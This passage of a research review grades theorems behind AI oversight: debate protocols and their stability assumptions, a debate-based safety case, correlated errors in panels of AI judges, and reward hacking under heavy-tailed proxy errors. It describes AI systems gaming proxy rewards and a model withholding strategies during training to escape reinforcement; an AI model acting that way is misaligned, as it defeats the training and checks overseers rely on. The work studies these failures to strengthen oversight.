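According to the abstract, an honest debater can win with effort "comparable" to its opponent's. The revised proof bounds the size of the estimator, ignoring constant factors, by

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where η = ε/ρ^(d+1).

Here q is the number of subclaims per claim, n is the length of the question in bits, d is the number of rounds, and ε is a margin of error. Size counts elementary operations, each of which may include running the prover's strategy once.

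A small case has q = 3, d = 10, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. Each claim holds if at least two of its three subclaims hold, and all three do. Changing a verdict takes two errors, so the stability ρ is 3/2. ρ^(d+1) is 1.5^11, or about 86.5, and 1/η² is about 3 million. The other factors multiply to 3 × 512 × 1,000 × 100, or about 154 million. The bound is therefore about 4.6 × 10^14.

The full tree of subclaims has only 3^10, or 59,049, leaves. An estimator that predicted the human's judgment on every leaf would do much less work than the bound permits, so the bound is vacuous in this case. The guarantee is also loose, because the proof allows the prover to be wrong on up to 5ε, or 25%, of questions.

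This is consistent with the theorem, which is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the effort grows as problems get larger. With each extra round, the number of leaves triples, while the bound grows by a factor of only about 1.5², or 2.25. The bound therefore eventually falls below the number of leaves, but with these numbers that happens only at 106 rounds, when the tree has more than 10^50 leaves. If the stability were 2 instead of 1.5, the bound would grow by a factor of 4 per round and never fall below the number of leaves. For the vote among 99 papers, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89.

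This is only an upper bound on the effort, and a much smaller estimator may do just as well. But the theorem doesn't explain how to find any suitable estimator. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers, which take exponential time to obtain, and the paper notes that nobody could run this procedure. In another research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute considers the exponential time probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. In practice, developers would have to rely on training to find a good estimator.

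A mathematician can define a tree of three-way votes with 200 rounds and a prover that has a formula for every answer, so the revised theorem has grade 4. However, the only examples of this kind that satisfy the assumptions of its claim about effort are far larger than any argument people will ever have.

### Rejecting delicate arguments

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If the stability of this argument is worse than an agreed limit ρ, the critic points this out and the prover loses. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters. The debate then continues with that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

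Suppose the prover names 66 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, when most of the 99 do not. At most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the prover's 66 claims are false, and a critic that picks one of them at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about a quarter, of finding a false one. If the prover names only 50 papers, this chance may be as low as 1/50, and the critic can reject the argument as too delicate.

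In general, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim each round, so a debate of d rounds has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a lie. In the small case, with ten rounds and a stability ρ of 1.5, that bound is about 1 in 58. Repeating the debate 172 times exposes a lie with at least 95% probability and takes 172 human judgments, far fewer than the 59,049 needed to judge every leaf.

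The guarantee also holds for each individual question, while soundness in the older prover-estimator protocol holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the prover-estimator protocol, the right estimator depends on the prover's strategy, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changes.

The critic now only has to understand how the subclaims support the main claim, without knowing whether they are true. For a majority vote, a very simple program could do that. The two AIs therefore no longer need to be similarly capable. The honest prover must still be able to answer every subproblem, and everyone must agree in advance on a correct rule for combining the answers. For example, "believe what most papers say" is a correct rule only in fields where most papers are right.

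Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for each question. If every step of the best argument has stability ρ, any method that can only put questions to human judgment, without knowing how people reach their answers, needs on the order of ρ^d questions. In the small case, 90% reliability requires at least 47 questions, and their protocol uses 132. The count includes questions that the critic answers by predicting what a human would say. The result assumes that the questions at the leaves are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

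In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use only one AI, because they doubt that two AIs would be equally capable and that one of them would be truthful. This AI, the prover, convinces a verifier that checks a few human answers. Instead of making assumptions about debaters, they assume that the final result is stable, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong. A vote of 66 to 33, for example, would have the same winner even if 16 of the votes were wrong. They also have a version for answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern, which could apply to a suitably encoded database. They cite a proof that no such method works for all computations, because if the outcome depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. So the approach without a debate also needs either stability or some other special structure.

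### Whether real arguments are stable

All of these theorems have mathematical witnesses, but none gets beyond grade 4 because none of the papers measures the stability of arguments that people or AI systems actually make. Brown-Cohen and Irving write in their blog post that they do not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

In its agenda, UK AISI expects most computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may first have to interpret a vague question, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows, regardless of later evidence. The theorems assume that everyone knows which points are unstable, which the agenda calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

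This warning is about the first version's definition, which required errors to shrink on the way from subclaims to claims. A single indispensable subclaim violates that requirement. The revised definition lets errors grow, but the protocol then needs more repetitions. Suppose an argument needs the right reading of the question as well as the majority of the 99 papers. Its stability is then 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9, instead of 3.9. If every claim in a ten-round debate had this form, the number of repetitions in Li and colleagues' protocol would rise about tenfold, which is a large increase but doesn't rule the protocol out. Arguments with many indispensable steps are still a serious problem, because debating them takes about as much work as checking everything.

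Barnes made a similar point in the comments on the 2025 post, noting that the definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with the comment.

Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked why the paper shouldn't change people's minds, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that this had been the problem all along. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognizing honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. With the ten ranges, for example, if x is prime, an honest prover knows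 that no range contains a factor, but its argument depends on all ten subclaims and is exactly as delicate as the dishonest one.

The participants largely agreed on what to do next. Barnes suspected that the honest debaters in the earlier human experiments could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving thought that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer very reliably, rather than a small improvement over a baseline. Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that test.

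### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes one for an AI that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person about one to three weeks. The AI works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers train it through debate and keep training it while they use it.

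The sketch rests on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better with another strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the AI rarely makes mistakes.
- Its error rate stays low during use because the training continues.
- Rare mistakes can't add up to a catastrophe in this setting.

The debate theorems support only the second claim, and only if arguments are stable and human judges are right often enough. One commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if people systematically underrate claims that sound negative. Irving called this a big issue and gave an example of the opposite bias, saying that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. Such shared biases also undermine the independence that voting requires.

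The first claim requires what the sketch calls exploration guarantees. A model might avoid certain successful strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, for instance by always withholding a counterargument to keep people from learning it. The equilibrium theorems would then imply little about the model's actual behavior. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this but doesn't yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee. Taken together, the sketch's assumptions therefore have grade 2, and UK AISI doesn't think anyone can currently base a strong argument for alignment on the sketch.

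## Independent judges: the jury theorem and panels of AI models

A vote among several judges can be much more reliable than a single judge if each is right more often than not. Developers apply this idea to language models by having a panel of models grade an answer, or one model check another's work, and counting agreement as evidence that the answer is right. The mathematical case for this goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem requires the judges' errors to be independent, as does the calculation about the two detectors in the first section.

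### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises:

- Competence: every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one judge is right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is.

Under the jury theorem's assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of judges, n, grows, and this probability approaches 1. This is because the share of correct votes among many independent judges settles near p, each judge's probability of being right, which is above one half.

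If nine independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(9, k)·0.8^k·0.2^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. This comes to about 98%, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 2%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give a more extreme example. If 100,000 independent voters are each right only 51% of the time, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They consider this absurd as a description of real electorates and blame the independence premise.

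The premises can be satisfied, though. Suppose someone sends a yes-or-no message nine times over a noisy line that flips each copy independently with 20% probability. A receiver who goes with the majority reads the message correctly 98% of the time. The theorem therefore has grade 4, but judges' errors may not be independent in this way.

### One meaning of "probability" for each premise

Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they may see the same evidence and share the same assumptions. The jury theorem assumes that judges vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that whether each premise is justified depends on what one treats as random, and that no choice justifies both.

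One option is to hold fixed the problem and everything that could influence more than one vote, such as the evidence, the discussion beforehand and the temperature of the courtroom. Then only private influences vary, such as how well each judge slept. Independence is defensible here, because things that don't affect each other are independent once their common causes are fixed. But competence then means that the judges are more likely to be right than wrong on this particular problem, which is probably false if, for example, an innocent defendant has confessed to protect the real murderer. It is hard to know whether the evidence is misleading without already knowing the right verdict.

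The other option is to draw the problem at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials. Competence is now plausible, since misleading trials are the exception and a judge who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse their verdicts. But the votes are not independent. Suppose we learn that a defendant is guilty and that 99 out of 100 judges voted to acquit. The evidence was probably misleading, so the last judge probably voted to acquit too. If the votes were independent, knowing the other 99 would not help us predict the last one.

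The noisy line shows that the premises don't contradict each other, so Dietrich's argument doesn't lower the theorem's grade. It does show that a persuasive argument for each premise can fail to support the theorem, because "probability" means different things in the two arguments.

For example, suppose 80% of problems are easy, and each judge gets them right with probability 0.9. The other 20% are misleading, and each judge gets them right with probability only 0.1. On each problem, the judges err independently. Overall, each judge is right 74% of the time. Nine fully independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 94% of the time, but these nine do so only 80% of the time, because their majority is nearly always right on easy problems and nearly always wrong on misleading ones. Adding more judges therefore hardly helps.

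### The repaired theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace both premises:

- New Independence: the votes are independent given the problem, including all the common causes.
- New Competence: on each problem, all judges have the same probability of being right. Across problems, this probability is 1/2 + x at least as often as it is 1/2 − x, for every positive x.

Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but they don't become infallible. The probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems on which judges are more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong. The example with 80% easy problems meets both premises. In that example, one judge is right 74% of the time, and larger panels approach 80%. The repaired theorem therefore has grade 4 too, and its conclusion is much more believable.

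New Competence requires more than being right most of the time. In another of their examples, a judge has a 99% chance of being right on the easy half of problems and a 49% chance on the hard half. A single judge is again right 74% of the time, but a panel of 10,001 would be right only about 51% of the time, because it would get nearly all the hard problems wrong. If the chance on hard problems were 51% instead of 49%, very large panels would be right almost always. Anyone relying on a very large panel therefore needs to know quite precisely how often judges are right on hard problems.

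Judges also have to be as good as one another on each problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better, since new members may be worse than existing members.

### What nine correlated judges are worth

The correlation r between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. For n independent judges whose individual errors have variance σ², the average error has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is instead

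(σ²/n)·(1 + (n − 1)·r).

This is the same as for a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

For nine judges with r = 0.4, the effective size is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. For a hundred such judges it is about 2.5, close to the limit of 1/r that the formula approaches as n grows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI judges. The effective size describes how much averaging reduces random variation, but how often the majority is right also depends on how errors cluster in groups of three or more judges.

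Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of nine language models were correlated. The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

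Kohli also simulated independent judges who made the same kinds of errors as the models, at the same rates. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. This matters for oversight because people are least likely to check an answer that every judge accepts.

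The simulation accounted for question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each question, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall. In Dietrich's terms, human disagreement captures few of the common causes of the models' errors.

Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. In another test, where the models chose the better of two responses and the right choice was set in advance, the panel was worth 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. People aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent ones.

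For panels of language models, the independence premise has grade 1 because Kohli and others measured it and found it false. Panels can still be useful. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best one. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points, which can happen when judges differ in skill. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than any single combination.

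### Better models, more similar mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A useful measure of similarity therefore counts only agreement above this rate. A pair with the same accuracy that is both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, halfway from 82% to 100%, would score 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each answer.

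"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

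Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. In their largest dataset, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

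Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, because some wrong answers seem more plausible than others to almost anyone. The differences between models are more informative. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain much of this trend. Accurate models might fail only on the hardest questions, where the wrong answers are especially plausible, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

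These studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. If the trend has continued, the newest models' errors are even more alike, but that needs to be measured.

### Why mixing model families helps so little

A natural remedy is to have a model from another developer do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on five datasets with 15 models from five families, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They write that oversight by a second model, including debate, assumes that the two models fail differently, and that this assumption is "almost never tested". That seems right about everyday use, though several research groups have now tested the assumption on benchmarks.

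They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, false agreement equals

p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. But if the second model also accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the share returns to 9.8%.

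Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, and false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

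Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, so these models, which were less accurate, appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure it for particular pairs than to choose pairs by family.

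Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The check can therefore show that models share errors, but passing it doesn't show that they are independent.

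### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs. The programs were very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on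 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Some of the errors were natural. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot about 180 degrees. Others compared cosines instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when numbers have limited precision. All the shared faults found in the first analysis involved students from both universities, so they didn't come from a single classroom.

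Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had used a casual process, too little testing, a small problem and student programmers. They said that their own, more rigorous experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered these points:

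- Voting fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults are different. The rival experiment had counted identical faults and had not tested for independent failures.
- The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. The students had already done their own testing, and their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments.
- The rival experiment also used students and a small program. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.
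- A NASA-led study of 20 other programs, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing about independence, mainly because of the NASA study. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that it was still an open question whether a stricter process would make shared failures rarer, and they never concluded that voting was useless. In their experiment, a majority vote among three programs failed on average about 40 times per million inputs, compared with about 700 times for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about once per million. For these programs, independence has grade 1.

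*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, repeats the experiment with AI agents from five companies, which wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares how many inputs made at least two programs fail with the number expected under independence:

| Programs | Expected | Actual |
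|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI agents' programs failed less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust their joint failures exceeded the expected number by a larger factor. The nearly equal totals in the three languages suggest that the agents misunderstood the same parts of the problem whatever language they used. As in 1986, voting still made the programs more reliable on average.

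Testing can refute independence, but confirming it is much harder when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. For critical aircraft systems, Knight and Leveson cite a limit of one failure per billion hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Engineers could avoid such long tests by multiplying the failure rates of two less reliable programs, but only if they already knew that the programs fail independently. The two detectors in the first section are easier to test. If they were given three million dangerous inputs and never both missed the same one, that would support the one-in-a-million figure with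 95% confidence, as long as the test inputs resemble those the detectors will receive in use.

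## Optimizing a proxy reward: two conditions put to the test

Shared errors weaken a panel of judges, and a single judge can also fail once a system optimizes for its approval. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train systems on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track.

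### Proxies that never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Two policies can tie on one reward and differ on the other without making the proxy hackable.

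Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot can raise the proxy only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. Leaving the kitchen dirty subtracts at most 1, so raising the proxy never lowers the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

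If the proxy counts only the attic, it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward favours cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Small differences in the weights can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

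### Why randomizing leaves only trivial cases

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and that the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic, 10% of the time, has a proxy reward of 0.1 and a true reward of 0.1. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable after all.

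Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them rates every policy the same or both rank all policies in the same order. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.) A constant proxy gives no guidance, and a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward is that reward on another scale.

The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. The weight is how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later steps discounted. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and policies with equal expected reward lie on a flat surface, or on a straight line if there are two coordinates.

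Suppose the true reward is x + y, the proxy is x, and the current policy is at x = y = 0.5. Moving to x = 0.6 and y = 0.3 raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. Two lines pass through the current policy's point, one along which the true reward is constant and one along which the proxy is constant. If they cross, a wedge between them contains points with a higher proxy and a lower true reward, arbitrarily close to the current policy. The main technical step is to show that small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move its point in every direction, so some policy lies in the wedge. Hacking can therefore be avoided only if the lines coincide. The two rewards then rank policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable because raising the proxy lowers the true reward.

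Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because these sets also allow small changes in every direction. Unhackability over all randomized policies therefore has grade 3, and the proof rules out a better grade. As with the functions in the first section that turned out to be constant, this condition looks desirable but has only trivial examples. A theorem that assumed a *non-trivial* unhackable proxy for all policies would have grade 1.

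### Finite sets of policies, and a missing premise

Skalse and colleagues report that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Before the changing reward reverses its ranking of any two policies, it must rate them as equal, and at that point it is unhackable but no longer equivalent to the true reward. In the cleaning example, if the kitchen's weight is lowered from 1, the proxy stays unhackable until the weight reaches 0. Below 0, the proxy favours a dirty kitchen over a clean one.

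*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs another premise, that the policies' points do not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one, any proxy that is not constant either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The original theorem covered sets of two policies, so it was false as stated. The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight, which seems right, but testing the theorem on the smallest set it covered would have exposed it. The corrected theorem has grade 4, with the cleaning robot as a witness.

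A neural network on a digital computer can represent only finitely many policies, so the finite theorem technically covers it, but the guarantee is weak. The theorem shows only that some proxy gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, without reversing any rankings. With an enormous number of closely spaced policies, that proxy may be almost identical to the true reward.

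A hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking either. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training is unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing proxy would give no credit for solving climate change, but this matters little because an agent is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, instead counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy meets this standard, which is much weaker because it compares only two policies.

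*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves the 2022 theorem in a different way and extends it to world models. If two world models rank policies differently and neither rates all policies the same, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper also bounds how large these disagreements can be. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the models' transition probabilities never differ by more than 1 in 10,000, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the two models can't prefer opposite policies in a pair by more than 0.01 each, out of a maximum total discounted reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 1 out of 100.

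### Errors with heavy tails

Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the predicted rating U as the true value V plus an error X, and ask what happens to V when someone selects strongly for U.

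Suppose an output's score is the sum of its true value V and an error X, which are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution. An output with a score of 6 then has, on average, a true value of 3 and an error of 3. That combination is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 6 with no error. Selecting for higher scores therefore raises true value and error equally on average, and true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

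Now suppose the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. This is a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The error reaches 10 once in a thousand times, while the true value does so about once in 10^23 times. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error, and the average true value of these outputs is only about 0.3. For outputs that score above 100, the average falls to about 0.03, compared with about 50 when the true value and the error are both normal.

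Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to what it was without any selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Here "catastrophic" means only that optimization gains nothing. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the true value instead grows without limit. The examples above meet the premises of both theorems, so both theorems have grade 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang independently reached a similar result about tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), and they distinguish optimization that becomes useless from optimization that does harm.

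### The penalty for leaving the original model

Developers usually penalize the new model for moving away from the original by subtracting a term from its reward. The standard penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new model and its probability under the original. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model's errors much.

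When scores are heavy-tailed, a new model can have a much higher average score than the original while staying close to it in KL divergence. Suppose the original model's outputs score above x with probability 1/x³, so they score above a million with probability 10^−18. A new model could raise that probability to 10^−5 and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would be more than 10 higher, because one output in 100,000 would score over a million. Its KL divergence from the original would be only about 10^−5 × ln(10^13), or 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

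Kwa and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that under heavy tails a model can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly improve it. However, the theorem shows only that such models exist, and whether training finds one depends on how it is done.

Other penalties can prevent this. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that preceded the paper, one of its authors cites a theorem by Laidlaw that uses the chi-squared divergence. In the example, this divergence is about 100 million, because it heavily penalizes making very rare outputs more common. The commenter calls the approach restrictive, since the original model must already be able to do whatever one wants the new one to do.

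### Measuring the tails

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy-tailed scores, because a model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and check whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range that occurs.

Two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on the random sequences and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

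Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the team also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's usual outputs, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Restricting Llama to the top-scoring one in 600,000 of its ordinary outputs would give about the same divergence.

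Later work mostly agrees. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that a normal curve fits the top 20% of scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in all nine additional cases it checked. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so heavy tails had to be created artificially for its experiments.

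But these measurements are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied scores from a toxicity classifier. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model seemed to change its tail index, a measure of how heavy a tail is, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The scores also looked heavy-tailed when Zhou used probabilities between 0 and 1, but light-tailed after a transformation that removed those limits. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard model of extreme values or check whether their estimates were stable. All of these studies also measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

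### Independence can fail even when tails are light

If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization should keep helping. But in earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and value are dependent, and write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They add that some reward models may have undetected heavy tails.

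A reviewer of the blog post called independence implausible, arguing that smiling faces are usually a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. The authors replied that they wanted to show that bad outcomes are possible even with independent errors. This is a good defence of the heavy-tailed result as a warning, but it doesn't help anyone who wants reassurance from the light-tailed result.

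The premise that the error is independent of the true value is hard to weaken. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true value and an error that averages zero at every true value. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This reward model is more accurate about the best outputs than one with an independent error of the same size. But strong selection favours middling outputs with large positive errors, so the gain in true value stays bounded.

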